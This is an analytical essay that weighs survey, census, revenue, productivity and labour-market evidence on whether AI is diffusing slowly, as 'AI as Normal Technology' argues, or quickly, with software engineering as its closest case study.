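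Other surveys show quite different levels of AI use. Stockton's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports Gallup's results for the first quarter of 2026. Half of employees used AI at work, and 28% used it daily or weekly. Only 21% of respondents said it was transforming how work was done at their workplace. According to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, respondents more often praised AI's help with particular tasks, such as summarising information, than reported better systems or structures at work.

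The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found much less use, with one in four workers using generative AI on the job in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a figure of about 41% for November, from the Real-Time Population Survey. The 16-point gap between these surveys, taken a month apart, is larger than the 12-point rise that Bick and his colleagues recorded in nearly two years. Comparing an early figure from one survey with a late figure from another can make that growth appear to double or disappear. Allen lists several reasons why such surveys might differ, including the wording, how substantial use has to be before people mention it, and a wish to give a respectable answer.

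Use is common in other rich countries too. Mingas (2026) reports that more than a third of people in Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) data used generative AI tools in 2025. Three quarters of students did, but only 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

### Many occupations, few tasks

For their September column, Bick and his colleagues measured AI use task by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, as listed in a Labor Department database, and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

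The economists call adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But most of the workers who perform a given task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and the share never exceeds 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. This looks like individuals experimenting. If employers had redesigned the work around AI, most people who do the same task would presumably use it in the same way.

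AI's technical abilities only partly explain which workers use it. Researchers often rank occupations by "exposure", the share of their tasks that AI could in principle perform. Equitable Growth says that some of these rankings explain about half of the variation in use. Some of the exceptions fit the slow view well. Exposure scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do, and the economists point to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Other occupations use AI more than predicted. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted rate, probably because their jobs also involve planning and communication.

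Occupation, age, sex and education do little to predict whether a particular worker uses AI. Experience with generative AI matters more, and people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that learning limits the speed of adoption. It also implies that use will deepen as today's beginners gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

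Outside work, 54.8% of adults used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier, according to the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026). Much of this use seems to matter little to its users. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". During several weeks off for his wedding, he used it only for searches and creative work such as a seating chart. Lambert works in the AI industry and thinks AI is, or soon will be, fundamental to office work, but he still describes the present as the first half-decade of a 50-year diffusion.

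### Which earlier technology makes a fair comparison

Whether use by 62% of adults counts as fast or slow adoption depends on what it is compared with. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the comparison with the personal computer. Bick and his colleagues had found that 40% of adults adopted generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a PC was expensive while a chatbot is free, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent with each. They thought it "quite possible" that, by some measures, AI had spread much more slowly than the PC.

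They gave no figure for the hours people spent at early PCs, so this was a conjecture, and later evidence has weakened it slightly. The working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described AI's adoption at work as being as fast as the PC's. The published version describes it as faster, and finds that overall use of AI has outpaced that of both the PC and the internet.

Some critics reject the PC as a comparison altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which all took off within years, are much closer to AI. It adds that surveys of adults leave out firms that use AI through their own software, and probably miss the heaviest individual users.

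Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against comparisons with social media, but they were criticizing a popular chart of how quickly apps reached 100 million users. ChatGPT did so in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Instagram. But social networks start slowly because they are of little use until one's friends have joined. The people who rushed to ChatGPT were curious early adopters, and the next 100 million users apparently took about another year. These are good reasons to discount the chart, but they don't answer the critic, because social media spread within years despite the slow start.

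Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures of adoption. Smartphones and search engines are good comparisons for whether people use AI at all, because they show how quickly people take up a convenient product when they don't have to reorganise their work to use it. The PC and electricity are better comparisons for reorganised work, because firms gained most from them after changing procedures, skills and buildings. Someone who accepts both comparisons would expect AI use to spread within a few years but stay shallow for much longer, which matches the surveys so far.

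Even Anthropic's researchers describe how AI spreads in much the same way as Narayanan and Kapoor, differing mainly in expecting a shorter timeline. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) call the speed of AI's adoption unprecedented. AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five, and the PC took 20 years to get into most American homes. They attribute this speed to AI's ease of use and the existing digital infrastructure. But they also find that AI use is concentrated in a few places and tasks, as with earlier technologies in their early years, and they expect firms to need time to restructure.

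How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk by a scholar of technology studies, more bluntly calls adoption to date "totally normal, and boring even". Early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy. The LessWrong critic might not object to this description, having conceded in the same post that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, while arguing that a slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one.

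### Why the official figure for firms nearly doubled

The best long record of AI use by firms comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about AI in "any business function".

Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, explains why such wording matters. One business may need AI to make what it sells, while another uses it only to automate customer service. The older question could exclude the second business.

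*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports the last result under the old wording and the gains in the two preceding years, so the earlier levels can be calculated.

| Survey date | Wording | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Producing goods or services | About 4% |
| October 2024 | Producing goods or services | About 6% |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
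| November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 18% |
| Late April to early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |

The new wording accounts for almost all of the jump from 10% to 18%. Use had been rising by about four percentage points a year, which would explain less than one of the eight points. A chart that joins the two series without a break makes adoption appear to nearly double around the end of 2025.

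Under the new wording, use has grown slowly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate of use moved between 17% and 20% from December to early May. It rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Nor did it change significantly in the information sector (39.7%) or in finance and insurance (33.9%). Agents were improving quickly in those months, so the flat figures somewhat support the slow-diffusion view, although five months is a short time. An August snapshot in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* (2026) still shows roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

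The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so its surveys provide a small record of forecasts. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in April that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI by mid-2025, and the actual rate matched. More than 20% then expected to use it in the first half of 2026, slightly above the 19.8% using it in early May. By late April, 23% expected to be using it within six months. Firms have predicted the overall pace well, and they expect a rise of about three percentage points in six months.

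The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because most firms are tiny. Suppose nine shops employ five people each and one company employs 155. If only the company uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% by firm but nearly 78% by worker. Allen finds a similar gap in data from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the Census Bureau's count, but business leaders' answers to another survey implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had done so. About 54% worked at firms that used large language models.

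### How far firms have changed their work

No survey measures reorganisation directly, so researchers use substitutes, such as the number of business functions in which a firm uses AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026 about 15 functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. That means only about 8% of all firms used it in more than three. Sales and marketing was the most common function, and production and distribution were among the least common. About 117,000 businesses responded, only a tenth of those asked, and they may differ from the rest.

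Employees sometimes use AI at firms that don't use it in any business function. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create any.

Yu and colleagues instead measured AI adoption among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed firms. They used the annual reports that these companies must file with the financial regulator, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them. They found the paragraphs about AI with a keyword search and had an OpenAI model score each company's adoption from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant no sign of current use, 4 required AI in production with explicit financial expectations, and 5 required AI to be a core part of strategy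 and deeply embedded across the business.

In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. The combined share of these serious users was up from 5% in 2022. But technology companies made up two thirds of those that scored 5, and only about 4% of companies outside the technology sector did so. No bank scored 5, although 85% of banks used AI in particular products or processes. Almost half of utilities showed no sign of using AI.

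These scores are an imperfect guide to reorganisation. Meta received a 5 for a passage about the systems that rank posts in its apps, and those systems are much older than ChatGPT. Some technology companies may score highly because they sell AI, regardless of how their own staff use it. A company can also reorganise its offices without telling investors. However, the scores agree well with independent evidence at the level of whole industries. Their correlation is 0.76 with the Census Bureau's figures and, for 2025, 0.87 with data on which businesses pay for AI products.

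Adoption that starts slowly can speed up later. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which this happens because firms hold back from a technology that might cause serious harm, watch what happens to others and become more confident as time passes without a disaster. The adoption seen up to 2026 could therefore be followed by either decades of gradual change or a rapid catch-up.

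#### Uneven use of Claude

Appel and colleagues had access to something that surveys lack, the record of what people did with Anthropic's model Claude in August 2025. To compare countries, they divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population:

Usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country with an index of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its population. Israel's index was 7 and Singapore's about 4.6, while India's was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. People in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much per head as people in India. Use was also uneven across tasks, and computing and mathematics made up 36% of conversations.

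Appel and colleagues also examined use through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets a company build Claude into its own software. Claude completed tasks with little human involvement in 77% of this business use, compared with about half of ordinary conversations. Many of these tasks would not appear in a survey of working hours.

In the API data, the most common tasks tended to cost more than the rare ones, which suggests that businesses care more about what a model can do than about its price. If so, better models should raise adoption directly, as the fast camp would expect. But complex tasks also required firms to give the model the right background information, and Appel and colleagues think some firms will first need to make expensive changes to their data and organisation, which is the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The data cover only one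 company's customers and are more than a year old.

### What people pay for

People can tell a survey that they use AI even if it hardly matters to them, but they are less likely to keep paying for it. Revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew much faster in 2025 than Ajeya Cotra expected. In December 2024, as she recounts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the three companies would together have annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of about $17 billion a year later. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion. In the same set of predictions, she overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark.

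Part of her error may have come from a bad starting figure. The organisers of the forecasting survey had told her that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $4.5 billion, but a friend who looked into it later put it at about $6.4 billion. She had predicted that revenue would grow by a factor of about 3.8. Starting from the higher figure, her forecast would have been about $24 billion, which is a fifth too low, rather than almost half too low.

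Cotra's median prediction for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Todd noted that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, even without xAI, so Cotra's median will almost certainly be too low as well.

Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. It more than tripled between December 2025 and July 2026, while the share of American adults using generative AI rose only from 56% in the last quarter of 2025 to 62% in the second quarter of 2026. Growth abroad may explain some of the difference. The rest must come from customers who spend much more than before, including businesses whose software calls a model unattended. An agent that works for hours on one request also uses far more computing power than a short chat, so it costs correspondingly more. Spending therefore reflects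 some of the intensive use that surveys of hours spent using AI miss.

AI companies' revenue is an imperfect measure of use. A firm can pay for AI that its staff ignore, and investors' money lets some start-ups buy more AI than their own sales would support. This revenue is also distinct from what technology companies spend on data centres. According to figures collected by Yu and colleagues, Google, Meta and Amazon planned about $500 billion of capital expenditure between them for 2026, much of it to meet expected future demand.

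### A grade for each measure

The slow forecast deserves a different grade on each measure, because its authors were not equally right about all of them.

| Measure | What Narayanan and Kapoor expected or suggested | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: any use | AI may be spreading no faster than the PC did | Probably wrong |
| Intensity: hours of use | Most people use AI lightly, and habits change slowly | Right so far |
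| Depth: reorganised work | Organisations take decades to adapt | On course in most industries, doubtful in technology |
| Spending | No forecast | Growth faster than a gradual account would suggest |

*AI as Normal Technology* was wrong about how widely AI would be used, but this does little to weaken its argument, because it already said that whether people use AI at all is a poor measure of diffusion. For the same reason, fast growth in the number of users is weak evidence for *AI 2027*.

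The slow-diffusion forecasts earn only modest credit for being right about intensity and depth, because *AI 2027* also predicted gradual adoption at this stage. The technology sector is harder to reconcile with the slow view. About 62% of its large listed companies scored 4 or 5 in 2025, only three years after ChatGPT appeared. Software companies may be the easiest to change because they already have the right staff and data. If banks and retailers reach the same level by 2030, that explanation will no longer be enough.

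Spending is the measure most likely to show soon which camp is right. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is still consistent with gradual diffusion, but growth at the current rate would not stay consistent with it for long. If revenue quadrupled every year for three more years, it would reach $6.4 trillion, or more than 5% of today's world output. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no revenue figure, but a transformation that takes decades requires this growth to slow well before 2029.

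## Productivity, jobs and the case of software engineering

Revenue counts what customers pay for AI and doesn't measure the economic gains that Acemoglu forecast. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He calculated this limit by multiplying a few numbers, so readers can easily see which ones it depends on.

### How Acemoglu reached 0.66%

Acemoglu used a result known as Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some of an economy's work cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly that work's share of the economy times the proportional saving:

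Productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving

To estimate the share, he began with a 2023 study in which researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania judged which tasks language models could speed up. Those tasks make up 19.9% of the US economy. Automating all of them would not be profitable, so he also used an estimate from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision and estimated that firms would profit from automating only 23% of the work it could do.

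He estimated the saving by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. In the other, an AI assistant made customer-support agents 14% more productive. The average is 27%, but it applies only to labour, which is a little over half of the cost of the work.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 19.9% × 23% | 4.6% |
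| Saving on total cost | 27% × labour's share of cost | 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. He lowered his estimate to 0.53% to account for harder tasks.

Acemoglu's predicted effect of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.066 percentage points a year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts annual growth in US total factor productivity from 2021 to 2025 at 3.9%, −1.1%, 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8%. The standard deviation is 1.8 points, about 27 times the predicted annual effect. If growth stayed that noisy, even an analyst who knew exactly what growth would have been without AI would need about 3,000 years of data to detect the effect with the usual confidence. The pandemic distorted the first two years, but even with the much smaller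 variation of the last three, detection would take about 175 years.

Revisions to productivity statistics can be larger than the effect Acemoglu forecast. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of yearly growth in output per hour since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it had lowered its count of hours worked. That 0.2-point change is three times his yearly figure. National statistics could therefore show that his forecast was far too low, but could never confirm it.

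#### The weakest input

The 23% is the most doubtful figure. As Yu and colleagues point out, Svanberg's team found that most uses of computer vision are not worth the cost if firms have to build the models themselves. But a firm that wants help with contracts or customer emails can instead rent a general model for a few cents a request. The formula would give 1.4% over ten years if half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, and 2.9% if all of them were.

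Acemoglu also left out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on why his estimate is so far below other economists', begins with the four channels he lists himself. His headline number covers two of them, the automation of more tasks and the help AI gives to people doing related ones. It omits the other two, which are improvements to work that machines already do and entirely new tasks and products. It also omits faster scientific research, which the fast camp expects to produce most of the gain.

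Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other researchers' estimates into the same formula and got results between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year. The median, 0.68, is ten times Acemoglu's figure. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to the growth of US output per hour for a decade after firms had widely adopted it. Gains of that size would become visible within years, so these forecasts are much easier to refute than Acemoglu's.

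The survey by Bick and his colleagues suggests that AI has already raised productivity by more than Acemoglu's limit for a whole decade. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of all working hours. If they spent that time producing more at their usual rate, and labour is a little over half of costs, total factor productivity would already be about 1.2% higher than without AI, nearly double Acemoglu's limit. But this assumes that workers judged their time savings correctly, which programmers in one trial failed to do, and that they used the saved time for work.

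Workers' gains from AI can also fail to reach the firm in several ways. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an experiment in which management consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate with AI than without it on a task beyond its abilities. The paper proposes multiplying any gain by two factors between 0 and 1, for how well the organisation uses its AI experts and how good its staff's incentives are. If both were 0.7, about half of the gain would be lost. Nobody has measured these factors, so the formula explains how a large gain for individuals could become a small one for the firm, but not how often that happens.

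### Growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. This means it grew by about 1.1% over the three months. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government had first estimated an annual rate of 3.4%, and that the revision came from consumer spending and from business investment driven by the AI build-out.

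The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The yearly increase in the second quarter was 2.2%. The bureau calculated the 2.1% before the upward revision to GDP, which would add perhaps a quarter of a percentage point. Productivity growth for the whole of 2026 can no longer reach 4%, the threshold in the sample question about the slow forecast.

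Headlines reported a larger figure, the 3.6% annual rate at which output per hour rose within the quarter. According to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes much recent discussion of a productivity revival. AI can't explain most of a revival that began three years before ChatGPT was released.

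#### Buying AI and benefiting from it

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more efficient. GDP counts a data centre as output when a company builds it, even if the servers then sit idle. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, in the government's first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%.

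Much of this equipment comes from abroad, and GDP subtracts imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $20 million. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) reports that, after the revision, business investment grew at a rate of 16.1% but trade took 3.21 points off growth, and links the drag to imported AI hardware. Spending inside the United States must therefore have added about 7.5 points, and trade cancelled more than two fifths of that. Yu and colleagues also find that the technology sector's capital spending comes from fewer than half a dozen firms.

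Output per hour has a similar problem, since workers with more equipment produce more even if nobody finds a better way to work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) separates these sources for 2025. (The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Source of growth in US output per hour | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
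| More experienced or educated workers | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Total | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Total factor productivity is the closest of these measures to what the forecasters mean by a gain from AI. Its growth fell by almost half in a year when many more people used AI at work, which counts against reading the headline numbers as an AI productivity boom. The 2025 figures are preliminary, though, and because they end before 2026, they are a poor guide to the effect of that year's agents.

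Weak hiring could explain the recent productivity numbers without AI. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes strong productivity to rising output and a labour force that is hardly growing. But firms might also be hiring less because AI lets existing staff do more, and total hours look the same in both cases.

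### What the J-curve can hide

Supporters of larger forecasts can blame weak figures on the productivity J-curve, the delay before firms' spending on training and reorganisation raises measured productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that national statistics count the hours that go into this investment but miss most of what it produces.

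Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm redesigns its work and overstate it afterwards. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year, and ten of them spend one year redesigning the work instead of making units. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has also created a valuable new way of working. The next year all 100 people make units again, and they produce 115. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than it was at the start.

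Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if the statistics had included the hidden investment associated with computers and software.

Yu and colleagues found a J-curve in profits among S&P 500 companies. Profit margins were lower at firms in the early stages of AI adoption than at firms with none, and higher at firms that had integrated it deeply. Revenue per employee, their measure of productivity, showed no significant relation to adoption. They make no claim about cause, and profitable companies can more easily afford ambitious AI projects. Revenue per employee is a crude measure, because a firm that replaces staff with contractors raises it without becoming more efficient.

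Redesign lowers productivity growth only while firms keep putting more work into it, so the theory cannot explain an unlimited run of bad years. In the example of the 100-person firm, productivity fell because the firm moved ten more people into redesign than the year before. Had it kept ten people there for a second year, output would have stayed at 90 and growth would have been zero rather than −10%. To hide an extra two points of growth every year for three years, firms would have to raise redesign steadily from nothing to about 6% of all work. Workers were using AI in only 6.3% of their hours in mid-2026, and most of that was ordinary work. Managers can redesign a process without using AI, so the comparison is loose, but a hidden boom on that scale is hard to believe.

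The productivity J-curve also fits the slow view rather well. The dip lasts as long as firms take to reorganise, which took decades with electricity. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a fast forecast has to add that AI will shorten the dip, and should say by how much, because a forecast with no date for the upturn could never be proved wrong.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

National employment figures show no sudden loss of jobs. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, both little changed from the month before, according to the Times of Oman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. His forecast runs until 2030, but the layoffs that would lead to such unemployment had not begun by September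 2026.

The more interesting dispute is about early-career workers. The best-known study to find losses, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. By July 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 but grown by 6% to 9% among older workers.

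A raw comparison like this could reflect trouble at particular firms, for example if young programmers tend to work for companies that borrow heavily and interest rates rise. The researchers therefore compared exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm in the same month. They first estimated that employment of the exposed group fell 13% relative to the less exposed group, and raised this to 16% in the November 2025 version. Because these figures are relative, the number of jobs lost is smaller than they suggest. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, with little or no decline where people mostly use it to assist them.

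Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) studied résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. After early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell behind that at other firms, while their senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring accounted for the gap, and dismissals did not rise. But firms that recruit AI integrators may differ from other firms in ways that also affect junior hiring.

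Researchers who studied whole occupations or the whole economy found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects above 1% in the first version of the study and above 2% in a later version, which had two years of data after adoption. Users reported saving about 3% of their time.

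In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had shifted only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The lab's updates into early 2026 reached much the same conclusion. In March 2026 Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They found tentative evidence that people aged 22 to 25 were getting fewer new jobs in exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant.

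These findings can all be true. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce and a third of them are in highly exposed occupations. A 16% fall in employment among that third would remove about 0.4% of all jobs, which is too small a change to show up in a study of the whole labour market. Young people who aren't hired also don't appear in layoff figures, and they may take other jobs or stay at university. The Danish data end before capable agents arrived, and they cover people who already had jobs.

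It is less certain that AI caused the decline among young workers. When employers stop hiring, beginners suffer first, and Marketplace describes a job market with few layoffs and little movement between jobs. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for shocks to the whole firm, but not for shocks to particular occupations such as programming. For example, technology companies hired far too many programmers in 2021 and then corrected. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors got similar results when they left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. The split between occupations where AI automates work and those where it assists workers is the hardest part to explain without AI.

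*AI 2027* has an advantage here because its forecast for late 2026 was specific. In the scenario, AI has begun to take some jobs and create others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The payroll data fit this description fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change in employment has also held up, but it did not cover which workers would be affected first.

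### AI writes the code

Software engineering is the best place to look for fast change because its practitioners like new tools, a computer can check much of their work, and few regulations apply to it. In his July keynote, Narayanan called it ironic that he and Kapoor had written about how lawyers and journalists should adapt, but software engineers and AI researchers had to face that question first.

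On March 10, 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

| Where | Share of code written by AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | About 29% | Around the start of 2025 |
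| Google | About half | Early 2026 |
| Anthropic, whole company | 70% to 90% | January 2026 |
| Many teams at Anthropic | About 90% | October 2025 |

The GitHub estimate is from Daniotti and colleagues, who trained a program to recognise AI-written code, and the others come from the companies. Amodei's forecast was wrong about the world, since even Google was far below 90% at the second deadline, but it came true about a month late for his own company's most enthusiastic teams. This gap is evidence about diffusion, because a company that builds the tool, understands it and wants to promote it reached that level at least several months before one of the most capable software companies in the world. Ordinary businesses were presumably further behind.

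The share of code written by AI is also an unreliable measure. AI can produce thousands of lines for a test that somebody runs once and deletes, and a person who rewrites an AI's draft may leave most of its lines in place. None of the companies has published a method that would let outsiders repeat the count.

#### From code to output

A programmer whose AI writes 90% of the code is not ten times as productive, because programmers also spend time understanding what users need, reviewing changes and finding bugs. If writing code takes 30% of a programmer's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the job still takes 73% of the original time, so output rises by 37%. If checking the AI's code then adds 10% of the original time, the gain shrinks to about 20%. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI use at the level of early 2025 had raised programmers' output, measured in submitted changes, by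 only 3.6%.

The productivity gain grows quickly once AI can also do the rest of a programmer's job. Agents in 2026 write programs, test them and look for faults. If AI took over 90% of the whole job, output per programmer would rise tenfold.

#### METR's trials

Controlled trials are the best way to measure how much AI improves developers' productivity, and the early ones showed gains. When Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a coding assistant to a random selection of almost 5,000 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks.

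METR's trial of early 2025 had the opposite result. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and had them list 246 real tasks from those projects, each lasting about two hours. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it and still believed afterwards that it had helped. The economists and AI researchers METR asked had predicted a speed-up of nearly 40%.

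Sceptics cited the trial frequently and often generalised too far from it. The developers in the trial knew their own code extremely well, so an AI could add little to their knowledge and had many chances to get unwritten rules wrong. Beginners, or experts working on an unfamiliar project, might have benefited.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

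Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up would bias the result downwards. For example, AI might halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the others. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, METR measures no benefit. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than its estimate suggested, and began redesigning the experiment.

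### Why there are still engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their explanation with the difference between tasks and jobs. They expected people to spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and controlling it. On this view, an engineer who no longer types code still decides what to build and is responsible for whether it works. In the keynote, Narayanan included taste and judgment among the skills people should build to complement AI.

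Some of this is advice rather than prediction. Narayanan urged his colleagues to set clear boundaries on what AI does, and warned of a stronger political backlash if they "simply roll over". If engineers still have jobs in 2030 because they insisted on reviewing every change, that would fit his hopes, but it wouldn't show that AI couldn't do the work without them.

The evidence so far mostly supports him on the number of engineers. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, but the company kept hiring people to supervise it. Yu and colleagues found that among technology companies in the S&P 500, those with deeper AI adoption had more employees. Size may explain this, since a large company can afford more AI projects, but there is no sign that the heaviest users of AI have replaced their staff.

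The first of three findings that count against Narayanan and Kapoor is the speed of adoption. Programmers went from trying an autocomplete tool to refusing paid work without AI in about three years, with most of the change in the last year. Narayanan and Kapoor expected habits to change slowly, but in this case they changed quickly. A defender can fairly reply that programming is the easiest occupation in the economy to change, and that other occupations could still take decades. But their essay did not list software as an exception in advance.

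The second problem is the fall in employment among beginners. In the ADP data, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and the middle of 2025. Part of this is surely the correction after 2021, because advertisements for programming jobs started to fall months before ChatGPT was released. But if experienced engineers keep their jobs because of their judgment, firms have less reason to hire beginners who haven't yet developed it. This explanation leaves open where the next generation of experienced engineers will come from.

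The distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't guarantee that controlling AI will need as many people as writing code did. An agent can review another agent's code, and each improvement in reliability reduces how much a person needs to check. Employment will fall unless demand for software grows at least as fast as output per engineer. If output per engineer rises by 20% or 40%, demand could easily keep up, since most businesses want much more software than they can afford, but a tenfold rise would require demand to grow tenfold too.

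## AI's use in AI research at the labs

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their case for slow effects would hold however much AI research sped up, but parts of it depend on capabilities arriving through ordinary human research. They argue that progress in many fields requires experience from real use, so slow adoption also slows invention. If AI does most of the research that improves AI, a laboratory could produce several generations of models while its customers are still adapting to the first, and the latest model might be able to do much of the adapting itself. Narayanan acknowledged this possibility in July 2026, when he called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement arrives.

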